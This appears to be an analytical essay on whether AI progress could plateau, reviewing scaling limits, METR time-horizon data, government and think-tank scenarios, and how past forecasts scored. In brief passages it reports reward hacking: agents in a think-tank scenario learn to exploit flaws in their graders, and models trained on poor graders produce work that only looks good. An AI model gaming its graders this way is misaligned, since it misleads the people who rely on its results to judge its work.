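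Prediction errors might also keep falling without making models more useful. Epoch AI checked this with GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training computation than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 percent higher than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and 26 percent higher on difficult mathematics. The usual gains from a tenfold increase in computation were 14 and 19 percent, so Epoch AI judged it roughly on trend. Epoch AI found the complaint that scaling is getting harder "compelling", because it requires so much money, power and chips, but saw nothing that would clearly stop scaling before 2030.

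The limit on reinforcement learning's share of training computation is a better reason to expect slower progress than the scaling laws themselves. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 and now uses most of it. If its share rose from 1 percent to 50 percent, for example, developers increased it fiftyfold on top of the growth in total computation, and they can at most double it again. Part of the recent speed of progress may therefore come from a shift to reinforcement learning that is now nearly complete.

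People who expect progress to continue reply that researchers will find other methods. When gains from larger pretraining runs seemed to be running out in 2024, reasoning models arrived. 80,000 Hours attributes this to researchers looking for new methods when the old ones start to yield less, and says they have found one every year or two. That is a short record from which to predict the next discovery, and it comes from a period when computation and research staff were both growing quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns in its study of Anthropic, which is some evidence that the search has not yet become much harder.

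### Work that is hard to check

The most persuasive argument for a stall applies only to tasks whose results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent improvement, and it works best when a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. Much valuable work can't be checked this way; it may take years to learn whether a research direction or a business strategy was good. AI might therefore become superhuman at programming and mathematics while barely improving at work that is harder to check. A programmer who spends half her time writing code would get only about 1.8 times as much done if AI made her coding ten times faster and the rest of her work no faster.

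One argument against a stall is that skills transfer between domains. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. Another is that AI can grade answers that no simple program could check, since judging a strategy is often easier than devising one. This requires AI to judge well, and METR's recent tests give reason to doubt that it does, since models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model trained on a poor grader's scores may learn to produce work that only looks good.

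80,000 Hours also points out that METR has found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its collection. But METR designed those tasks to have clear criteria that a program can score, so even the messy ones are tidier than most jobs. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole and not just by automatic tests. It is still unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and wants much more testing of this kind.

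If the skeptics are right, progress will stall first in work whose results cannot be checked. It could then slow elsewhere too, because once AI had automated the checkable tasks, revenue would level off, free models would catch up with paid ones, and investors would have less reason to fund the next training run.

### Transform or slow down by 2030?

80,000 Hours argues that AI improves because computation and research effort grow very fast, and that neither can keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. Chips and power limit computation, and the supply of skilled people limits research effort. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no industry can keep multiplying its skilled staff at that rate. If growth in both computation and staff slows dramatically, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years. So between about 2028 and 2032,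 either AI will do enough of the research and earn enough money to overcome these limits, or progress will slow.

The premise about inputs is sound, give or take a few years, but the two options do not cover every case. Selling AI to lawyers and accountants might bring in trillions of dollars, enough to fund chip factories and power plants, while people still did most of the AI research. Or human researchers might find a method that needs far less computation, a discovery on the scale of deep learning. 80,000 Hours thinks discoveries of that size come along about once a decade. In either case, progress could continue at its recent rate even though AI had not transformed its own development.

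Progress could also slow even if AI takes over AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort makes AI more capable. The second step can fail if researchers don't have enough computation to test their ideas. Davidson takes the recent speed-up at Anthropic as evidence against the strongest claims of this kind, but still finds it plausible that computation will become the bottleneck later.

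An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues allows a rough calculation of how much AI labor would be needed. Suppose that training computation, computation for experiments and research labor have all been tripling each year. Suppose also that experiments and labor matter equally for finding better algorithms, and that better algorithms contribute as much to progress as training computation does. If growth in both kinds of computation then fell to 1.5-fold a year, research labor would have to grow 24-fold a year to keep progress at its old rate. More chips could supply 1.5-fold growth in the number of AI researchers, but the remaining 16-fold would have to come from better or more efficient ones. Different assumptions would change the figure a lot, but AI could do most of the research and still fail to make up for the slower growth in computation.

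If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will reach a work year in late 2028, before the limit on chips is likely to slow progress. 80,000 Hours gives rough odds of 40 percent for transformative AI within the next few years, 30 percent for a medium course in which progress slows first but transformative AI still arrives before 2036, and 30 percent for everything else. It warns that these estimates can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. The argument supports a forecast that the yearly chance of a transformation will fall if none has happened by about 2032, but it gives little reason to expect capability to stop rising then.

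### Slowing down on purpose

The odds from 80,000 Hours all assume there will be no major pause. Governments or companies might choose to slow AI even if they had plenty of chips, data and money. Mowshowitz, who thinks very rapid progress would probably kill everyone, points out that the companies could stop themselves or others could stop them.

The effect of legal restrictions on AI progress would depend on what they covered. A delay in releasing finished models would delay customers' access without slowing the frontier, which includes unreleased models. A waiting period before a company could use a new model to build the next one would slow the frontier itself. If each generation now takes six months, an extra three months would lengthen the doubling time by half. A cap on training computation would leave researchers free to improve algorithms. Only a broad ban that also covered research,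 and that every leading country enforced, would be likely to cause a stall.

Such a ban would be hard to maintain. 80,000 Hours doubts that a regulatory crackdown would prevent progress forever, because the military and economic advantages of AI are so large, although a crackdown could delay progress a lot. Each country would worry that others were cheating, and outsiders cannot easily see what a company is training. A partial ban might give the lead to whoever ignored it.

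A deliberate slowdown also complicates forecasting in a way that a shortage of chips does not, because forecasts can influence whether it happens. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60 percent chance of very rapid progress if nobody imposes a pause, and a 10 percent chance of a pause if nobody expects rapid progress. Her unconditional forecast of rapid progress is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. But every ten points in her published forecast raise the chance of a pause by five points. If she publishes 54 percent, a pause becomes 37 percent likely and the true chance of rapid progress falls to 38 percent. Only a forecast of about 42 percent would still be correct after she published it. If rapid progress then fails to arrive because governments believed her, it would be unfair to call her forecast a false alarm. She could avoid the problem by publishing the 60 percent figure and stating that it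 assumes no pause.

Forecasts of a stall may make a deliberate slowdown less likely by weakening the case for restraint. But they may also help cause a stall by frightening investors.

### Why the bend is hard to see

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then flattens out below a ceiling. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR did not fit an S-curve because it had seen no sign of slowing. It explains that with data from only the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

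Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After n four-month periods, an exponential reaches 2ⁿ hours, while an S-curve with a ceiling of K hours reaches K × 2ⁿ / (K − 1 + 2ⁿ).

| Months | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 hours | S-curve, ceiling 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |
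| 48 | 4,096 hours | 804 hours | 98 hours |

The present horizon of about a work week falls shortly before the 24-month row. At 24 months, a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers the horizon by only 6 percent. Even a ceiling of 100 hours lowers it only from 64 hours to 39, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The bend also gives little warning, because the growth rate on an S-curve has halved only when the horizon reaches half its ceiling, with less than one doubling left.

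The shape of a trend also depends on the units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the underlying skills had improved steadily, horizons would have grown quickly up to 30 minutes and then more slowly. Their growth did not slow, which suggests that the skills were improving faster.

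### Tests that stop registering progress

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the upper limit of its abilities, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. David Rein of METR said it was no exaggeration to call the estimate "extremely noisy". Models have since reached or nearly reached the maximum score on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. A better model could gain at most two percentage points on any of these three tests.

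METR's update of November 20, 2026 dealt with this problem by adding longer tasks. The old collection could not measure horizons beyond 16 hours, and that limit might have been mistaken for a plateau. With the new tasks, METR found that the exponential trend had continued. But in the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", partly because longer tasks take more human work to time. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. If horizons keep doubling every four months, models will soon outgrow such tasks. Evaluators can estimate the human times instead of measuring them, but the results are then less certain.

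Progress can go unnoticed when a test is too hard, as well as when it is too easy. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. This is evidence of how good AI is today, but not of a stall, because a model could improve a great deal and still fail a pass-or-fail test. Graded scores from several generations of models would be more informative.

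Naam compared results over time and found that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is perhaps the best sign so far that progress in everyday work lags behind progress on benchmarks. But the comparison covers only four months at one company, and employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

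Gaps between releases can also look like plateaus. If capability doubles every four months but a company releases a major model only every eight, its best public score stays flat for eight months and then jumps fourfold. Evaluation adds a further delay, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model. METR also does not test every model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had not published a time horizon.

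### When to declare a stall

How long scores must stay flat to indicate a stall depends on how noisy they are. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If two independent estimates were each that uncertain, the true horizon would have to grow about sixfold for the difference between them to be statistically significant. At one doubling every four months, that would take about ten months. A flat result after ten months would be reasonable evidence against continued improvement at that rate, but it would not rule out a slowdown. A sixfold rise would take 21 months if the doubling time had lengthened to eight months, and more than two years if a shortage of chips had lengthened it to eleven. Better tests would shorten these periods, as would more estimates if they did not all share the same errors.

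The history of the field is another reason to wait about two years before declaring a stall. If new methods arrive every year or two, a year without progress may only be the gap before the next method. People who thought in 2024 that progress had ended made the mistake of declaring a stall too soon.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a second measure that depends less on software tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. GPT-5 scored 150 about thirteen months earlier, so the frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, it would rise 30 points in two years. A shortage of chips might slow growth by a factor of 2.7, which would reduce the two-year rise to about 11 points. A reasonable threshold for a stall would be a rise of less than 5 points in two years, well below both figures.

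Flat scores are weak evidence of a stall unless companies are trying to improve them. Before anyone declares a stall, at least two leading developers should have trained models with substantially more computation, or with a new method, and found them hardly better than the old ones. Evaluators with access to unreleased models should also confirm that the companies have nothing better. The tests should be hard enough that scores could still rise, and some should grade ordinary work that no program can check. If scores kept rising in mathematics but stayed flat in ordinary work, that would justify declaring a stall only in ordinary work.

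Without a visible cause, nobody could confidently identify a stall that began in December 2026 until around the end of 2028, but a forecaster could revise her probabilities sooner. Suppose she starts with a 10 percent chance of a stall, 30 percent of a slowdown and 60 percent of progress at or above the recent rate. She thinks a year of flat scores has a 90 percent chance of occurring in a stall, 30 percent in a slowdown and 5 percent otherwise. After one such year, she should give a stall and a slowdown 43 percent each, and progress at or above the recent rate 14 percent. Knowing the cause would let her change her forecast even faster. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories, she could forecast a stall or a severe slowdown within days, while scores were still rising on the chips already installed.

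## How forecasters have treated the possibility of a plateau

A forecaster who thinks AI progress might stall can describe in detail what would follow, give a stall a probability, leave it in whatever probability remains after she describes the outcomes that interest her, or not mention it. Readers can later check a description against events and score a probability given to a stall, but they can do little with a remainder.

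The idea of a plateau is older than today's AI. In 2007 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the idea of a technological singularity, gave a talk about what might happen if it never came. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay "The Future of Humanity", from the same period, treats a plateau as one of four possible fates for humanity, along with extinction, repeated collapse and a posthuman condition. Both looked far ahead, whereas "Five Worlds of AI" (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, applied the idea to current technology. In its AI-Fizzle scenario, progress soon stalls and AI disappoints people, though it still has a significant effect. Governments and think tanks have since described plateaus in enough detail for their descriptions to be checked against events.

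### The OECD: a stall at the level of 2025

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four courses AI could take: a stall, a slowdown, continued progress and an acceleration. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and asked a wider group of experts to comment. For each course, they scored the best AI systems of 2030 on nine abilities, from language to robotics, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The systems of late 2024 had scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the stall, the 2030 scores are the same as those of late 2024. In the acceleration, the two physical abilities reach 4 and the other seven reach 5.

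For each of seven kinds of task, they also extrapolated the length of task that AI would complete more than half the time in mid-2030. Three of the seven show how much the results varied.

| Course | Assumption | Software engineering | Mathematics | Using a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | one more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| Slowdown | each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days | 17 days | 3 hours |
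| Continued progress | doublings at the present rate | 24 days | over a month | over a month |
| Acceleration | each doubling comes 10 percent faster | over a month | over a month | over a month |

The days seem to be 24-hour days, because GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, doubled every seven months from August 2025, reaches 24 such days after eight doublings, in the spring of 2030. The two days in the slowdown would therefore be about 48 hours of work, more than a normal working week.

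In the OECD's stall scenario, AI is no more capable than it was in 2025, though developers have made it easier to use and firms keep adopting it. It finishes in minutes some jobs that take a person hours, but it needs detailed instructions, invents facts and loses track of longer work, and someone has to review its output. Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag near the speed of sound made faster flight impractical. AI could stall because of a limit on what larger models or more reasoning practice can achieve, a drop in investment, public caution or government policy. The paper focuses on capabilities and barely discusses how a stall would affect jobs or growth.

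Hobbs and colleagues list reasons for and against each course. Against a stall, they argue that developers will probably find some useful new ideas in five years, as they have in the past, and that larger models would still bring some improvement even if the gains were disappointing. Those are good reasons to think a slowdown is more likely than a stall, but the paper assigns no probabilities. The experts mostly described systems consistent with a slowdown or continued progress. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, which for some included a stall, and they had little confidence in their predictions. An official planning for 2030 therefore can't rule out a stall, and these forecasts don't show her how much to spend on preparing for one.

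The exercise used information up to October 2025, and AI progress has since outpaced parts of it. AI can now complete software tasks that take people about a work week, which is roughly ten times the length in the stall scenario for 2030 and close to the length in the slowdown scenario. Even the acceleration scenario was too slow at first. If the first doubling from GPT-5's time horizon took seven months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon would reach about 13 hours by December 2026, or about 20 hours using METR's revised figure for GPT-5. These comparisons do not apply to the robots in the scenarios, because METR's tasks do not test robots.

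Progress could still stall next year, but the systems available would then be much better than those in the OECD's stall scenario. A ministry that used that scenario to test a policy on supervising AI-written software, for example, would be assuming weaker tools than those already on sale.

### The British government: a floor that rises

The UK Government Office for Science has written two sets of scenarios for 2030. The first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dates from the preparations for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 but was not published until April 2025. In its "AI Disappoints" scenario, AI has improved somewhat since the early 2020s but more slowly than many expected. Investors are looking for the next big thing, and uptake is mixed. The scenario scores 1 out of 5 for capability.

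The office's staff built the five scenarios from five uncertainties, such as capability and safety. They gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations, and discarded the inconsistent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. "AI Disappoints" was included because people thought it worth discussing, so its place among the five does not imply a 20 percent chance that it will happen.

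The second set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, has six uncertainties and five new scenarios. The scenarios fall into three groups, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. None of them is a plateau. A capability score of 1 now means that AI in 2030 is substantially better than in mid-2026. Two and a half years earlier, the same score meant a modest improvement on the early 2020s, so anyone comparing only the scores would miss how far the lowest outcome had risen. Like the OECD, the office gives no probabilities.

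Two scenarios in the new set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", describe AI with nearly the same capabilities. In both, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, beats experts wherever a computer can check the answer, and matches a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks. It speeds up AI research without fully automating it. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation, open-ended work and decisions about values, and they still have to step in from time to time to help the AI.

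In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows because computing power and specialized data run short and existing model designs reach their limits. A market correction in 2028 puts many start-ups out of business and holds back growth for a while. Firms restrict what AI may do because of legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition, so it adds very little to the economy and displaces mainly junior staff who do routine work. Defenders keep up with most cyberattacks.

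In "Open Frontier," a geopolitical conflict disrupts the chip supply. Businesses turn to cheaper models whose weights anyone can download, and which have almost caught up with the best private ones. Many more firms use AI, so it adds modestly to growth and displaces considerably more workers, while attackers generally outpace defenders. China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe. Knowing only that progress would slow after 2028 would not be enough to predict which of these two economies would follow, because the difference between them comes largely from how widely AI spreads and partly from the cause of the slowdown.

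The office also looks ahead to 2040 and suggests that slow progress could leave institutions more exposed to a later breakthrough. Developers would keep searching for a new design, and organizations might either use the extra time to prepare or stop paying attention. A stall scenario that ends in 2030 omits this risk.

Part of the new set of scenarios was out of date within months. In both slow scenarios, AI in 2030 struggles to produce novel insights, and the office's lowest capability score describes systems that cannot drive scientific breakthroughs on their own. AI passed that level in mathematics in autumn 2026. METR's difficulty in getting useful evaluations from models suggests that the description of open-ended work still fits AI in December 2026 well.

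### The Centre for Future Generations: a plateau with two endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, described a plateau in a story with dated events. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts futures by whether automated research makes capability grow quickly and whether one actor or several control the most advanced AI. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG chose the scenarios to be plausible and thought-provoking, and gives no probabilities for them.

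"Plateau" assumes that larger models bring sharply diminishing returns once developers have used up the good text on the internet, that agents lose track of long tasks, that firms take years to fit AI into complicated work, and that investors lose patience. Its story begins in mid-2025 with reasoning models that are good at mathematics and code but give confident wrong answers, such as that bowling balls float. Companies train agents on tasks that software can grade, but the agents learn to exploit flaws in the grading, and the skills they do gain carry over poorly to other tasks. A trade war and economic trouble in the United States make large data centers harder to fund.

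In one scenario, AI progress has flattened by late 2026, and developers concentrate on models small enough to run on a phone. Early in 2027 FrontierAI, a fictional market leader, makes a last bet on a training run that uses five times as much computation as any public model.

In one ending, the training run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash and many start-ups close or turn to consulting, but tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants, research tools and digital companions. Doctors learn to cross-check AI's diagnoses. The slower pace gives most people time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

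In the other ending the run succeeds. A rival soon publishes the weights of a similar model, and in December 2027 a research collective breaks that model's protections against misuse. Hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments, and the major powers pass laws against publishing very large models. The flat stretch in this ending lasts less than a year, so it is a pause that people mistook for a plateau. Policymakers had stopped expecting AI to give anyone a decisive military advantage, and they treat the breakthrough as an isolated success.

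In CFG's story, progress has flattened and money is short by December 2026. In reality, the exponential trend has continued and investors are still spending heavily. CFG correctly predicted that software teams would routinely use coding agents by mid-2026. Its account of agents that game their graders also describes a real weakness of reinforcement learning, though that weakness has not stopped progress. The story's dates make it easy to prove wrong, which is an advantage over the OECD's list of possible causes.

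### Slower by choice, and the remainder

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent AI scenario, does not include a plateau. Written by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues and published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, it has superhuman AI arriving in 2027. It then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, which start from roughly the same premises. In the slowdown, people who do not trust their most advanced AI choose to switch to Safer-1, a system whose reasoning they can read in English. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes AIs still doing all the coding and most of the intellectual work, and quickly making progress that would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. Progress in this ending is slower than in the race ending but still faster than in 2025.

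Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a technical limit was possible. "AI 2027" is set in that year because they considered it the single most likely one, though their median dates were somewhat later. The later part of their probability distributions included the possibility of a plateau, which the story did not show.

The same group's later forecasts do not give a separate probability for a plateau. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. With Halstead's settings, their model gave a 70 percent chance that this would happen by January 2030 and almost 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead found the model overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent could include a permanent stall, a long slowdown, or steady progress towards a milestone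 that turned out to be further away than expected. The forecast does not separate these outcomes, though the world in 2035 would be very different under each. The 30 percent that 80,000 Hours gives to "everything else" has the same drawback.

Halstead's 20 percent excludes a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues admit that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts did too. Their published notes implied that they allowed for government intervention, but some of the group had been assuming that there would be none. They have now agreed to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. That date is a recommendation, and the group's forecasts assume that nobody follows it, so a difference between the date and the forecasts doesn't mean that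 the group has changed its mind.

Few forecasters estimate how likely slow progress is, though Karger and colleagues asked economists to do so. By contrast, the academic forecasts that Cunningham criticized implicitly assume a plateau.

### The reaction to GPT-5

In August 2025, GPT-5 disappointed the public, and forecasters had to decide how to respond to an apparent plateau. According to a reader's comment on Greenblatt's post about the model, the launch led many people to expect advanced AI to arrive later than they had before.

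Greenblatt's own update was more careful. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw a real possibility of very fast progress, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons had still doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt cut the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent, but only from 50 percent to 45 percent for the start of 2033.

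The near date moved more because a year without a leap made a leap soon less likely, while that year's steady, fairly quick gains made it safer to extend the trend for several more years. Those gains counted against the idea that AI had reached the top of an S-curve shortly after GPT-4. One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. The objection was fair, since a company's choice of product is poor evidence of what frontier AI can do.

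Others saw the same months as confirming their existing views. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) argued that AI progress had not stalled, and that researchers would have many other paths to try if it did. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on that post, agreed that progress was rapid but was surer than ever that language models would not lead to AGI, and gave them only about a 20 percent chance of becoming a transformative technology. Progress on benchmarks could not settle their disagreement, because Ruthenis doubted that such progress led to AGI at all.

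Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. Applied to METR's revised figure for GPT-5, that rate would have given a horizon of about 23 hours by now. The actual horizon is about 40 hours, so the forecast was too slow, but it was far closer than a forecast of a plateau would have been. Others who had expected faster progress also moved their dates, both later and earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

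### How the forecasts scored

Most recent forecasts of AI capability have been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of results with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. What they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

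Todd, who wrote the original version of the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, in August 2025. The table compares some of the panel's forecasts, and Todd's, with the results. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
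| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (all frontier companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who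 predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for having forecast too little progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread benchmark scores. On a steady curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20, but it looks much smaller. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says later forecasts were more accurate.

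Some other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked what scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, though they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. These results make the LEAP panel's performance look worse, because better forecasts were possible with what people knew at the time. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the median forecaster in the other survey had predicted for the end of 2025.

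The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and a habit of expecting little change may work better on those subjects than it has on AI.

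One company's formal forecast is nearly due. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports this forecast but is skeptical of it. Today's models may meet that standard in mathematics, but their weak judgment suggests that they do not yet meet it in most fields. If the forecast follows Todd's pattern, in which company forecasts generally take up to three times as long as promised, it could come true as late as 2030.

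### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusual among scenarios because it contains enough numbers to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated a pace for each number. If AI reaches a level after six months in the scenario but after twelve in reality, the pace is 50 percent. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 percent. By July, with more data, a preliminary estimate was about 75 percent.

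The predictions behind the overall number varied in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The story predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. Progress on time horizons ran at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the group's model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

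The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave between 58 and 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the range to between 70 and 90 percent, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in what they graded. They also recorded qualitative misses. In the story, China merges its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, but this had not happened, and the leading American companies were less secure than the story described.

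Even with these doubts, *AI 2027* did well, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Many readers had thought it wildly aggressive, but progress has run at three quarters of the speed it predicted. That is a smaller error than putting an event 28 years too late, as another forecast seems to have done. Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities did better on its effects. Most of them, Todd included, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. A forecaster can expect capabilities to advance far too slowly and still be right about the economy for a couple of years, because AI takes time to spread through it.

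### Using the record for the next forecast

Kokotajlo uses the grading to produce new forecasts. The method is to write a detailed story, later measure how fast events are following it, and adjust the remaining dates to match. At 75 percent of the story's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. By November the group had revised its forecasts again. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI is now speeding up its own development by an amount that the story does not reach until five months later.

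This method works as long as real progress follows the story's path at a different speed, but it cannot give warning of a stall. If progress ran at 75 percent of the story's pace until the middle of 2028 and then stopped, the measured pace would be 75 percent until then, and anyone forecasting from it would expect the next milestone to be on its way. After the stop, the measured pace would fall slowly, because it is an average over the whole period since April 2025.

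Forecasters who assumed a rate between an old trend and a faster new one underestimated progress in 2025, so it is sensible to start from the recent rate when forecasting the next year or so. It is less clear how much confidence this deserves. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and company revenue all rose faster than most forecasters expected, but they depend on the same models and training methods, so underestimating all of them may have been a single mistake. Nearly all the capability questions also concern work that a program can grade, so the record provides little evidence about whether people underestimated progress in other work.

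We can learn even less from it about the probability of a stall. Suppose that in mid-2025 Ana put the chance of a stall within a year at 40 percent, Ben at 85 percent and an optimistic colleague at 10 percent. Their forecasts implied chances of 60, 15 and 90 percent that progress would continue, and it did. That is strong evidence for the optimist over Ben, by a factor of six, but only weak evidence for the optimist over Ana, by a factor of 1.5. Someone who had trusted Ana and the optimist equally should now give them weights of 40 and 60 percent.

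Even that small adjustment applies to a stall in 2025 or 2026. Shortages of chips and skilled staff might slow AI, but probably not before about 2028, so the forecasters who expected progress to continue have not yet had to predict the effects of those shortages.

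## Research automation with and without further progress

If AI lets researchers in a field get ten times as much done, the field will advance faster at first. Whether it keeps that speed depends on whether the AI keeps improving. A standard model from growth economics shows why, and it also helps interpret the evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development.

### A one-off speed-up and a lasting one

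In the model, a field's stock of knowledge A grows at the rate

g = θ(uL)^λ A^(−β)

L is the number of researchers, which grows at rate n. *Uplift*, written u, is the factor by which AI speeds up their work, so u = 1 without AI. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1 because people duplicate each other's work or wait for the same equipment. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort makes knowledge grow twice as fast. The exponent β again measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

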